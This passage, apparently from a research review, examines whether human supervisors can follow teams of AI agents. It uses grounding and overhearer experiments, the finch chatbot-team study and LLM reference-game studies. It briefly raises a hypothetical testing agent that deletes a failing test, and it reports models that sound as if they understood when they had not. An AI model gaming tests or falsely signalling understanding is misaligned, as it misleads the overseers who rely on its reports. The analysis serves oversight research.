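A supervisor reading messages between agents has some advantages over the people in these experiments. The most important is probably having a searchable record. Schober and Clark's late overhearers had no access to the first two rounds, whereas a supervisor who sees an agent mention "the legacy check" can search for the message that introduced the phrase. This should remove much of the disadvantage of arriving late, as long as an agent explained the phrase somewhere. If the agents never explained it because they could both see the same file, the supervisor is more like the builders with the bad recordings, who gained little from being able to rewind.

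Wang and colleagues tested how well AI models could follow a conversation as overhearers with access to the full transcript. They used recordings of ten pairs of people matching pictures of dogs and baskets over four rounds. The human matchers made no mistakes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o averaged between 46% and 77% accuracy, depending on the round and the pictures. When GPT-4o received all four rounds at once, its accuracy on the later rounds fell by 14 to 26 percentage points. These models are far behind those of late 2026, so their scores don't indicate how well a current model would do. The results do show that an overhearer can have the whole record and still be unable to use it well.

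The supervisor can also look at what the agents are talking about. Simple bystanders gained nothing from hearing descriptions of figures they couldn't see, while the omniscient bystanders did much better. By analogy, a supervisor who reads the messages between two programming agents without opening the code may learn surprisingly little about what they have agreed. Opening the relevant file puts the supervisor in a position similar to that of the omniscient bystanders.

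Attention is a bigger problem, since people who supervise agents often do something else at the same time. Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, had two people talk for five minutes while a third sat nearby playing computer chess. They rotated roles until each person had overheard one conversation. In a surprise memory test after a 20-minute video, people recalled 30% of the ideas they had expressed themselves, 23% of those their partner had expressed to them, and 12% of those they had overheard. When they said who had expressed an idea, they were right about 96% of the time for their own conversations and 90% for the overheard one. Every overhearer was playing chess, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of distraction from that of not taking part. A log that shows who said what makes it easy for supervisors to correct mistakes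 about who expressed an idea, if they go back and check.

A supervisor can often interrupt too, and the second matchers in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment caught up quickly once they could talk. But those matchers had a reason to speak about every figure, because the task couldn't continue without them. Agents can keep working without their supervisor, who has to notice that something is unclear before asking about it. An overhearer who has confidently picked the wrong figure has no reason to ask. Experiments that let human judges question AI systems test more directly whether asking helps.

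Supervision also has a different measure of success from the matching tasks, where the right answer was whatever the director meant. A supervisor may understand what an agent meant and still need to judge whether it was a good idea, and an outsider's distance could help with that. Suppose a user asks a lead agent to remove old accounts, meaning those that nobody has used for two years, and the lead tells another agent to "clean up the old accounts". Much like Keysar and Henly's informed overhearers, the user knows the intended meaning and is listening to someone else convey it, so they may well notice that the second agent could take "old" to mean accounts created long ago. They are less likely to notice that their own request was ambiguous in the same way.

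## Did users of a chatbot team work harder and predict it less well?

Even a supervisor who can join the conversation has to keep track of more partners in a team than with a single agent. The first prediction was that this takes more grounding effort and makes the agents harder to predict. Pinhanez and colleagues at IBM Research in Brazil came closest to testing it. They concluded that people predicted a team of chatbots better than a single chatbot, without significantly more effort, although they had expected the team to be harder to work with. Their data support this conclusion only weakly, but do suggest that seeing what each agent is for helps people.

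### One adviser or four

The researchers used *finch*, a Portuguese-language chat program that advises on low-risk investments. They had designed it for Brazilian bank customers who know little about finance. Its four chatbots share one chat, which looks like WhatsApp. Three are experts, one each on savings accounts, treasury bonds and bank certificates of deposit (CDBs). The fourth, InvestmentGuru, guides the conversation and summarises the experts' answers.

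For example, when a user types "R$5000 2 years", InvestmentGuru passes the question to all three experts. The CDB and treasury bots each estimate that the money would grow to between R$5,700 and R$5,800, and the savings bot estimates R$5,500 to R$5,600. InvestmentGuru then adds that CDBs and treasury bonds yield more. If the user then asks what a CDB is, only the CDB bot replies. An expert replies when the user names it or raises its topic. Otherwise, the bot that spoke last usually replies.

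For the single-adviser version, the researchers changed the interface so that every reply seemed to come from InvestmentGuru, though the hidden experts still produced the same answers. In the team version, each bot had its own name and colour, the experts introduced themselves at the start, and users could address one of them by typing @ and its name. Nobody told the participants how many chatbots there were, but everyone the researchers later interviewed had counted correctly.

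### What users asked about

In an online study, people imagined that they had won a month's salary and wanted to invest it for two years. Sixty-nine people finished, 33 with the single adviser and 36 with the team. They chatted for as long as they liked, then chose an investment and rated the system.

The outcomes hardly differed. The two groups chose similar investments and found *finch* about equally knowledgeable, useful and trustworthy. When *finch* recommended an investment, 82% of the single-adviser group and 86% of the team group agreed with it.

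The researchers sorted users' messages by purpose to compare how people worked with each version. They left out very short and very long conversations, which left 19 with the single adviser and 22 with the team. The table shows the average share of a user's messages in each category.

| Purpose of the message | Single adviser | Team | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about *finch*'s three products | 0.36 | 0.47 | p = 0.045, one-tailed |
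| Asking about other finance topics | 0.17 | 0.10 | p = 0.023, one-tailed |
| Simulating or comparing returns | 0.26 | 0.19 | Not significant |
| Conversational upkeep | 0.22 | 0.23 | Not significant |

Upkeep means greetings, thanks and dealing with questions that *finch* failed to answer.

Pinhanez and colleagues reasoned that knowing which questions a chatbot can answer is a basic part of predicting its behaviour. People with the team asked more about what *finch* knew and less about what it didn't, so they seemed to predict it better. Mutual predictability is one of Klein's requirements for joint activity. The researchers also treated upkeep as a sign of how much work people put into common ground. Human groups tend to need more upkeep as they grow, but here the share of upkeep was almost the same. They called this evidence partial, and suggested that better prediction may have offset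 the extra work of dealing with more partners.

### Is that better prediction?

Participants in the online study did not have to predict anything. Someone who asked about treasury bonds may have worked out that *finch* covers only three products, or may just have been reacting to a bot on the screen with treasury bonds in its name. One participant in a later laboratory study said that the system covered three investments because there were three gurus, and added, "I did not think asking about other types of investments". This participant correctly understood what *finch* knew, but may also have stopped wondering what else it could do.

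A direct test would give people a list of questions, ask which ones *finch* could answer, and then check whether they were right. The researchers asked the laboratory participants what the system knew and didn't know, but reported quotations and no scores.

The statistical results are also fragile. Pinhanez and colleagues used one-tailed tests to check an impression they had formed from graphs of the results. A one-tailed test looks for a difference in only one direction, which makes it easier to pass, so researchers should choose the direction before they see the data. An ordinary two-tailed test would double the p-values to about 0.09 for questions about the three products and 0.046 for other finance topics. They also compared four categories, which makes it more likely that at least one difference would appear by chance. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by four,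 to get 0.0125, and neither result passes that even with a one-tailed test. The two results are also not independent, because the shares add up to one, so if people ask more about the three products, they must do less of something else.

The researchers also compared the distribution of message types and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). The test appears to treat messages as independent, even though each person wrote several, so it probably overstates the certainty. Readers can't recalculate the result from the paper because the published counts for the team version don't add up to the stated total.

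### Was it really no extra work?

The similar shares of upkeep, 0.22 and 0.23, are weak evidence that the team required no more upkeep than the single adviser. With 19 and 22 conversations, a two-tailed test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. If the difference were that large, the average person using the team would devote a bigger share of messages to upkeep than about 82% of the people using the single adviser. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, the researchers would have needed about 64 conversations in each group.

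*finch* also failed often in both versions, because it matched each question to an answer that someone had written in advance. Pinhanez and colleagues suggest that people put so much effort into basic repairs that any extra effort the team required went undetected. Current chatbots fail in this way far less often, so repeating the study today might reveal a difference that *finch*'s failures hid.

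Upkeep includes small talk but leaves out much of the effort of grounding, such as the time people spend reading replies or deciding whom to ask. In the full set of 69 conversations, the single-adviser version averaged 364 seconds and 31.7 messages from both sides, or about 11.5 seconds per message. The team version averaged 387 seconds and 26.6 messages, or about 14.5 seconds per message, which is about a quarter longer. The researchers did not test this difference, and some of it may have been idle time, but it is consistent with people needing some thought to choose between bots.

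In the laboratory study, 16 people thought aloud while they used one version for about five minutes, then tried the other and compared them. One person using the team said, "I'm thinking here to whom I'm going to ask now". Twelve of the 16 would recommend the single adviser to a friend, often because it was less complicated and more direct. Several disliked having to choose a bot or type @ to reach it.

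These preferences may partly reflect habit, since 11 of the 16 people had used a single chatbot before, although seven of those had had a bad experience with one. People also didn't always judge the versions accurately. One who preferred the team thought it gave more detail about taxes, but both versions drew on the same answers. Still, such a strong preference for the single chatbot would be hard to explain if the team took no extra effort to use.

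Chaves and Gerosa (2018), in *Single or multiple conversational agents?*, found a similar mismatch. People discussed a trip with either one chatbot or several, while experimenters secretly wrote the chatbots' replies. The conversations had equivalent structures, but people reported more confusion with several chatbots and adopted strategies to organise who spoke when. So conversation logs can look the same even when one condition is harder for the user.

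### Several partners or visible roles?

*finch* changed two things at once by giving people who used the team more partners and a constant reminder of which products the system covered. The single adviser listed its three products in its opening message, but that message soon scrolled off the screen. In the team version, each expert's name included one of the products.

How people recovered from failures suggests that this mattered. In the laboratory, people in both groups scrolled back when they got stuck. Those with the single adviser usually went back to the opening statement about what they could ask, while those with the team more often went back to the investment figures. People with the team may not have needed the opening statement, because they could already tell from the bots' names what to ask.

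An older experiment kept the visible roles the same and changed only how many partners people thought they had. In *On Understanding Discourse in Human-Computer Interaction*, Maglio, Matlock and colleagues (2002) tested whether Clark's account of conversation applies when people talk to computers. If it does, people who think they are speaking to several devices should have to build common ground with each one. A rival view is that conversation simply transfers information. If so, separate devices should be easier to use because each one shows what it can do.

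Eighteen people did office tasks for a fictitious manager by speaking to four screens, one each for email, the calendar, travel and the address book. The experimenters told one group that a single system controlled all the screens, and the other that the screens were four independent devices. In both cases, people in another room watched and changed the screens without knowing which group the participant was in.

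| | Told: one system | Told: four devices |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that relied on something said earlier | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Requests that addressed a device by name | 1.7% | 14% |
| Average time per action in the address book task | 21 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Actions for which people looked at the right screen before speaking | 80% | 96% |
| Errors, as a share of actions | 20% | 16% (no reliable difference) |

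For example, someone who had just registered the manager for a conference could say "add event to calendar" and leave the system to work out which event. People who thought they were speaking to one system did this more over time, in 8.5% of their requests in the second half of the session, while the other group almost stopped, at 0.6%. The other group seem to have assumed that the calendar had no access to what they told the email screen. Three of them gave up on ordering a vegetarian meal for the manager's flight.

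Maglio and colleagues concluded that a single system was easier to use, as Clark's theory predicts. The errors don't support that conclusion, and the percentages count requests, not people, so they probably make the results look more certain than 18 participants can justify. But both groups could see what each screen was for, so believing they had several partners was enough to make people repeat themselves and to slow down at least one task.

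An earlier study in the same kind of office, by Maglio, Matlock and colleagues (2000), found that people naturally address individual devices rather than the office as a whole. According to the 2002 paper, they mostly looked at a screen to address it and rarely named it. Pinhanez and colleagues credit the 2000 study with showing that having one partner is easier, but that result comes from the 2002 experiment.

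These results are compatible with *finch* if working with several partners takes more effort but visible roles make a system easier to understand. The two effects could then have partly cancelled out in *finch*. This is a guess from small studies of very different systems, but an experimenter could easily test it by building four versions of *finch*, with either one chatbot or four, and with or without a permanent display of the topics each can discuss. If the labels explain the result, a single adviser with the three topics always on the screen should do as well as the labelled team, and a team whose members have names like "Guru 1" should lose its advantage.

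### Comparisons with language models

*finch* could give only prepared answers, whereas the newer studies use language models, which write their own. In *From Dyads to Groups*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked people to discuss a distressing personal problem with either one or two support agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and had neutral names such as "Agent 1". People rated how much the conversation had helped on a seven-point scale, and the average was significantly higher with two agents (5.39) than with one (4.83). The researchers attribute the difference to people feeling more connected to the agents.

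That advantage may not be reliable. In two later experiments with much the same procedure, pairs of agents without assigned roles scored 4.91 and 4.82, about the same as the single agent in the first experiment. The comparison is rough because the participants were different, but a robust benefit should have held up better. The first experiment's analysis also treated most participants' two sessions as if they came from separate people, which tends to exaggerate significance.

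Hu and colleagues then compared groups of two, three and four agents, and found no significant difference in how helpful people thought the agents were. They suggest that more agents may increase mental effort unless each one contributes something different. They didn't measure effort or ask people to predict what the agents would do, so the experiment doesn't show whether the larger groups were harder to follow.

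Other recent studies have similar gaps. *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (2025) compared one agent with several for help reading research papers. The single agent always represented one discipline outside the reader's expertise, while the system chose the group's disciplines to suit the situation. A difference between the conditions could therefore come from the disciplines rather than the number of agents. *Perspectra* (2025) compared a new interface for working with expert agents with an ordinary group chat. Both had several agents, so the study did not test whether a team is harder to work with than one agent, only how to present a team.

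*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes multi-persona systems, which present several characters to the user, often with the same model behind all of them, from multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task and coordinate. For the user, *finch* was closer to a multi-persona system. Its bots never talked to each other, except when InvestmentGuru passed on questions. The researchers left out conversations between bots because a single adviser couldn't have reproduced them. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, one request to the model produced both agents' messages. Neither study made people follow work that agents were doing among themselves, which is where the effort of monitoring should rise most.

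The number of agents may also affect how certain people feel. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which several agents shifted people's opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars and violent video games more than one agent did. People with a team in *finch* were not significantly more likely to agree with its advice, though that advice concerned investments rather than contested opinions. If three coding agents report that a change is safe, a supervisor may feel much more reassured than if only one had, even if all three run on the same model and have made the same mistake.

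A better study would measure whether people resist bad advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), on advice from several AI systems, measures how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong. Its questionnaire also covers mental effort and whether people felt pressure to conform. A study that used these measures to compare one agent with a team could show whether the team made supervisors better informed or only easier to persuade.

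### What a role label can tell a supervisor

An agent's name helps people only if they know what that agent can do. In *One Agent Too Many* (Clarke, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024), 19 people asked questions of four commercial voice assistants: Amazon Alexa, Google Assistant, Houndify and Ford's Adasa. In one version, people chose an assistant for each question. In the other, the system sent the question to all four and played the answer that seemed to fit best. People rated the automatic version 86 out of 100 for usability, compared with 56 for the version where they chose. The automatic version also answered 71% of their questions correctly, compared with 57%.

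All the participants had received an overview of the assistants, but one still complained, "I don't know what each assistant is capable of." Only one participant had heard of Houndify beforehand, and none had heard of Adasa. Knowing what Adasa did would have helped, because independent judges in a separate test preferred its answer for 99% of questions about cars. With a name like "Car Guru", people would have known where to send those questions, as they did from the experts' names in *finch*. But the automatic version also had the advantage of comparing four answers before choosing one, while people had to pick an assistant before hearing any. So Clarke and colleagues' results don't show how much of the difference came from the names.

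In interviews for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), some people who build teams of agents expressed a similar view from experience. One said that users often don't know what a system can and cannot do, and may rely on it too much or misuse it. This builder wanted systems to state their limits. Others thought that a chat or a flow diagram of the agents' messages would help people understand how the agents coordinate. These are builders' opinions, so they don't show how much such features would help.

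People may also learn an agent's role by watching it. In their last experiment, Hu and colleagues instructed some agents to offer sympathy and others information. Participants then rated each agent higher on the kind of support its instructions called for. Pairs with different roles scored 5.01 and 4.90 for helpfulness, depending on which agent had which role. Pairs of sympathetic agents scored 4.59 and pairs of informative agents 4.30. Hu and colleagues count this as support for mixing roles, but the overall difference was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.087).

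A supervisor needs to know more than an agent's role. Someone using *finch* mainly had to predict which questions each bot could answer, and the bot's name helped a lot with that. An agent called "tester" will presumably run tests, but a supervisor can't tell from the name whether it will fix the code when a test fails or delete the test. To predict that, the supervisor needs to know what the agent has done so far and how it has understood its instructions.

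## How does conversation with an AI differ from conversation between people?

A supervisor who wants to know how an agent has understood its instructions will usually ask it or read what it writes. According to Clark and Brennan, this works between people because both partners look for evidence of understanding, try to keep their combined effort low, and reuse the terms they have agreed on. Language models can do much of this when trained or explicitly told to. Otherwise, most experiments so far have found that they do less of it than people do, and that the person has to compensate.

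### Agreeing on names

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, adapted the tangram experiment and put either a person or a model in each role. An LVLM is a large vision-language model, which can take in images as well as text. The director saw 12 photographs of baskets in a target order and described them in a text chat. The matcher had the same 12 photographs and four extras. Each pair played four rounds in the same roles. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off so that it would reply quickly.

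| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy per round | Change in words per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | −75 |
| Person | Model | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) | −129 (not significant) |
| Model | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | −25 (not significant) |
| Model | Model | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | +11 (not significant) |

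Only the human pairs became both more accurate and more concise over the rounds. In round 1, pairs of models used about three times as many words as pairs of people, and human directors with a model as matcher had the longest conversations. By the third round, one human pair had settled on "scary rodent" for a basket. Human matchers mostly answered "got it" or "done", while the model tended to repeat whole descriptions, such as "tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket with two small loop handles".

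Poor grounding probably doesn't explain all of the fall in accuracy. After the first round, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which would mislead any matcher. It also had the text of earlier rounds but not the pictures. When Zeng and colleagues switched reasoning on, pairs of GPT-5.2 got between 92% and 100% right in round 4. They saw no sign of common ground in these scores because accuracy didn't rise steadily, but pairs that start at 92% or higher have little room to improve. They also ran each setting only once or twice. The wordiness finding is more reliable because it held in all of these variations.

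*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task and the slightly older GPT-5. The director described one of ten tangrams, and the matcher, who could not reply, tried to pick it out. Both then learned whether the choice was right. The partners played 50 turns, swapping roles after each one.

| Pair | Accuracy, first to last ten turns | Words per description, first to last ten turns |
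|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two models | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |
| Person and model | 54% to about 70% | In between, about 30 at the end |

Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points in the mixed pairs, which the paper describes as failing, compared with 12 in the human pairs. But the mixed pairs started far behind the human pairs and remained far behind. One reason may be that people and models described the figures differently. Human pairs used only analogies, such as calling a figure an ice skater, in 68% of descriptions, while pairs of models did so in 5%. GPT-5 also failed to learn from its human partners' successes, whereas directors in every other combination stuck more closely to a description that had worked than to one that had failed.

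In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Messages in its games with people were then about as short as those in games between people, and accuracy improved a little, but human pairs were still clearly more accurate. Long messages were therefore not the only obstacle. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to start with similar ways of seeing the figures, as two copies of the same model presumably do.

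In June, researchers from both teams investigated why pairs of models got worse in one study and became nearly perfect in the other. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 sessions of the basket task with pairs of models, this time keeping the earlier pictures available. Some directors received general advice to be informative but concise, while others received explicit orders to shorten their descriptions every round.

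All the pairs were now accurate, but only the blunt orders made them brief. The newer GPT-5.5 averaged 710 words per round with the general advice and about 170 with the orders, a 76% reduction. Its descriptions shrank from about five words per basket to under three, with 97.5% accuracy. GPT-5.2 also became much briefer, although its accuracy in the last round fell to 92.5%. The models could evidently use short names but didn't cut their wording unless ordered to. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, such as the output format, so the orders may not explain the whole difference. Nobody tested whether the short names would have helped a person.

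Two models can also share terms without having agreed on them. A *conceptual pact* is a temporary agreement between particular partners about how to describe something. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) concludes from tangram games between 45 pairs of models that the models succeed without forming such pacts. A familiar phrase in an agent's message is therefore weak evidence that the agent remembers what it and its supervisor meant by it.

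### Who asks when something is unclear?

Early measurements suggested that models did little to establish shared understanding. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) gave models the same conversations that people had taken part in and compared the models' replies with the people's. The models' replies were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act, such as a clarifying question.

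*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared logs of people chatting with OpenAI models to typed dialogues in which a person played the assistant. A model labelled the function of each turn.

| Share of that speaker's turns | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for or offers clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant says more than the user reasonably asked for | 45% | 5% |
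| User asks for or offers clarification | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |

Models clarified as rarely as human assistants did. The paper's best-known finding, that models were three times less likely than humans to clarify, compares models (2%) with their users (6%). The gap in follow-up requests, which build on what someone has just said, is more convincing. Users made about 16 times as many as models, but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants.

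How often users had to correct the models is better evidence that the models asked too little, though the tasks differed between the two sets of conversations. Misunderstandings also tended to recur. In one set of logs, 12% of first turns signalled a misunderstanding, but after one such turn, the next had a 30% chance of doing so. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, or some requests may be hard throughout.

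More recent models ask more, but how much depends on the model and the situation:

- *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave agents workplace tasks and a way to question the user. GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, in 23%.
- In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked about one question per task when the missing detail was critical and the user was described as a supervisor. It asked about one per five tasks when the detail hardly mattered and the user was an executive, who presumably had less time.
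- Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, had a model play 44 different users who requested tasks on websites in their own words. When the task was to find information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. None of the other seven models did so in more than 5%.
- *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent specifically to clarify, and it asked about 85.6% of vague instructions.

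These percentages have different denominators, so they don't form a trend, but they show that a low rate of asking is not a fixed property of language models.

Asking more questions helps only if the questions are good. Of the 609 questions Li and colleagues recorded, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to recover the performance it lost when users phrased requests in their own way.

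Evidence from real use is more favourable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments. The comparison with interruptions also doesn't show whether a human programmer would have asked more.

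### Who pays for a long message?

The principle of least collaborative effort assumes that longer messages take the speaker more effort. Suppose a colleague types 40 words a minute and you read 240. A 240-word message takes them six minutes to type and you one minute to read. If they can halve it without losing clarity, they save three minutes and you save 30 seconds, so even a writer who cares only about their own time has a reason to be brief.

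A language model can produce the same message in seconds, without fatigue. Cutting it in half now saves only the reader's 30 seconds. In Clark and Brennan's terms, formulation and production costs have almost vanished for the model, while reception and understanding costs remain for the reader. Because the model's own effort no longer keeps the message short, it would have to take the reader's time into account for its own sake. Jones and colleagues likewise note that models have no built-in incentive to be concise.

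Developers often train models with an automatic scorer that imitates people's preferences between answers. Critics quoted by Shaikh and colleagues argue that these scorers favour longer answers, which could help explain why 45% of the models' turns said more than the user had asked for.

Some of this extra text may be worth reading. Cohen's tutors also put more into each typed message, and a long answer that covers your next question saves you from asking it. But the human assistants in Shaikh and colleagues' comparison also typed, and they gave more than the user wanted in only 5% of their turns.

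If missing costs are the problem, adding a cost should help. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) tested this with versions of Gemma 3, a Google model, that described pictures over repeated rounds. According to Jones and colleagues' summary, the models formed conventions with human listeners when their training rewarded success and penalised long messages. The model was always the speaker, so this doesn't show that it would adopt a listener's terms. But it suggests that developers can train models to show some of the restraint that typing imposes on people.

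People who work with a model also seem to do more of the adapting. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, they wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 40 people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The model referred to the pieces by codes such as "ID 10", and people began using them too. This saved typing, but some people had to remember which piece each code stood for. The model also kept adding full descriptions, which people still had to read.

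People don't need to worry about offending an agent or looking slow to it, so asking for a third explanation should be easier than with a colleague. It is less clear whether people take advantage of this. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they thought their partner was an AI. In the basket experiment, some human matchers started by asking questions, then seemed to decide that the model wasn't going to help and gave up.

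### What does a fitting reply show?

Clark and Brennan treat a relevant next turn as good evidence of understanding because someone who has misunderstood will often say something that doesn't fit. A language model learns to produce text that fits what came before, so it can give a fitting reply even when it has the wrong interpretation, which makes the reply weaker evidence of understanding.

Suppose you think there is a 70% chance that your partner has understood a request. The numbers here are invented, but they show how the reasoning works:

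| | Chance of a fitting reply if they understood | Chance of a fitting reply if they misunderstood | Your estimate after a fitting reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 95% | 20% | 92% |
| Model | 99% | 80% | 74% |

A fitting reply from the model raises your estimate that it understood you by only four percentage points, compared with 22 for a fitting reply from the person, even though the model gives fitting replies more often. The difference comes from how often each would sound right after misunderstanding you.

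Shaikh and colleagues found a similar problem with acknowledgements. The models in their logs used phrases like "I understand" so often that the researchers thought it gave a false sense of understanding, and users often had to correct the models afterwards.

Poelitz and colleagues argue that counting repeated terms and acknowledgements may not measure common ground at all, since a model can repeat a person's words simply because they are in the conversation. They looked instead at what a person and GPT-4.1 managed to do together in a game. One was the helper, who could see a pattern and told the other, the worker, which four of 24 pieces to place where. In half of the games, the helper could also see the worker's progress.

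Pairs of a person and GPT-4.1 solved more puzzles when the helper could see the pieces being placed, but they didn't improve over four puzzles. Clark and Krych's human pairs made up for a hidden workspace by talking about twice as much, and stayed accurate. The human-AI pairs used about as many words either way, and when the view was hidden they asked for and made fewer corrections and made more errors. In one hidden-view game, a person asked "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see their progress, then moved on to the next piece. In a shared-view game, a person told it to rotate a cream-coloured piece. On the next puzzle it placed the same piece unrotated, and the person had to correct it again. Its replies sounded cooperative in both games. The study had no comparison group of human pairs, and GPT-4.1 is well behind current models.

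Conversations between people can also end in agreement although the participants have different things in mind. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied such conversations in *Illusion of Alignment*. In their example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging some code. The engineer agrees and studies PyTorch, but the lead meant an older system called Lua Torch, and nothing in the transcript reveals the mistake.

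Liu and colleagues write multiple-choice questions about what was agreed and have each participant answer alone. If the answers differ, there may be a disagreement that nobody has noticed. Across 18 real meetings, a model trained to write such questions found an average of 2.89 disagreements that participants confirmed they hadn't voiced. The best model without this training, GPT-5.4, scored only 49.5 out of 100 on invented dialogues with planted disagreements, using a measure that penalises both missed disagreements and false alarms. The meetings were between people, so the study doesn't show that misunderstandings are more common with AI. The method does suggest a better way to check an agent's understanding than asking "Do you understand?" For example, a supervisor could decide which of three accounts an agent should delete, then ask the agent to choose one before revealing the answer.

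Clarifying questions can reassure people too much, even though they seem like better evidence of understanding than a simple "I understand", since they show that the model has identified missing information. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an AI assistant. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before receiving advice, and the other half received it straight away. Each person got three pieces of advice that the researchers had prepared beforehand, two of which broke a requirement listed on the screen.

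| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the advice | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Accepted correct advice unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted wrong advice unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions were about as good at telling correct advice from wrong advice as people who hadn't. They accepted correct advice more often than wrong advice by 24 percentage points, compared with 22 for the others. They accepted more of both kinds, which was partly reasonable because the advice now matched their preferences. The problem is that people accepted wrong advice 60% of the time when the error concerned something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else.

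For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wants to install the lock themselves, then recommend a self-installation lock that arrives in two weeks when the deadline is one week. Because the assistant has shown that it registered the preference, people seem to treat the whole topic as settled. Zheng and colleagues can't tell how much of this comes from the exchange of questions and how much from receiving personalised advice. Either way, evidence that an assistant had understood one thing made people less likely to reject its mistakes about something closely related.

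### What people expect from a model that has done well

People also use a partner's earlier answers to judge what the partner will get right next. If a colleague can fix a difficult bug, you expect them to fix an easy one. This works less well for language models, which can succeed at a hard task and then fail at one that looks easy.

Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied these expectations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples of how people's beliefs about one question changed after seeing whether an answer to another was right. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of AI models. People generalised consistently enough for software to predict their judgements. But when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions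 people would choose to give them, because their good answers had encouraged people to rely on them for questions they were likely to get wrong.

The models in that study are old, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But the remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to predict, and a long run of good answers gives people less practice at spotting them. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people's general trust in the assistant was about the same in both groups. The questions changed how closely people checked a particular piece of advice, which a questionnaire about trust would not have measured.

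Human-like behaviour can also lead people to mistake an AI for a person. When GPT-5 wrote short, analogy-based descriptions in Jones and colleagues' second experiment, 59% of its partners took it for a person, compared with 12% for the ordinary version. Pairs with the human-like version were still much less accurate than pairs of people. Someone who takes a model for a person may expect it to remember an agreed name or to say when it doesn't understand.

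People may correct some of these expectations with experience. According to Anthropic, people new to Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned where it tends to go wrong, or they may interrupt more because they no longer approve each action beforehand. The figures compare different users, and people who found the tool frustrating may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

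## Do agents ground with each other, and can a supervisor see when they fail?

A team's supervisor also has to follow what the agents tell each other, usually as an overhearer, which puts the supervisor at a disadvantage. Two agents can have a conversation that looks well grounded and then act on different plans. The mismatch may not be visible in their messages, and even experts who study the log afterwards often disagree about where the failure occurred.

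### What a supervisor can read

Agents share information mainly by sending each other messages, reading and changing the same files, and reporting to a coordinating agent that briefs the others. The record a supervisor can read afterwards depends on the system, but each channel tends to leave different gaps in it.

| Channel | What the record usually holds | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The text and who sent it | What else the recipient had in front of it when it acted |
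| Shared files | The current contents, and earlier versions if the system keeps them | Which version each agent had read |
| Coordinating agent | The instructions it sent and the reports it received | Any sign that it left something out when passing information on |

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, distinguish logs of agents' outputs from full traces, which also include everything each agent received. They examined 184 failures for which researchers had only the agents' outputs. In at least 21% of them, developers could not reliably work out the cause from those outputs.

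Shared files and databases cause another problem because they can change after an agent reads them. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) had an AI assistant work on simulated telephone accounts and changed a figure after the assistant had read it. The assistant acted on the old figure in all ten runs, even when the software checked each action against the rules. Someone who opened the account later would see only the new figure and might conclude that the assistant had miscalculated.

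### Agreements that don't hold

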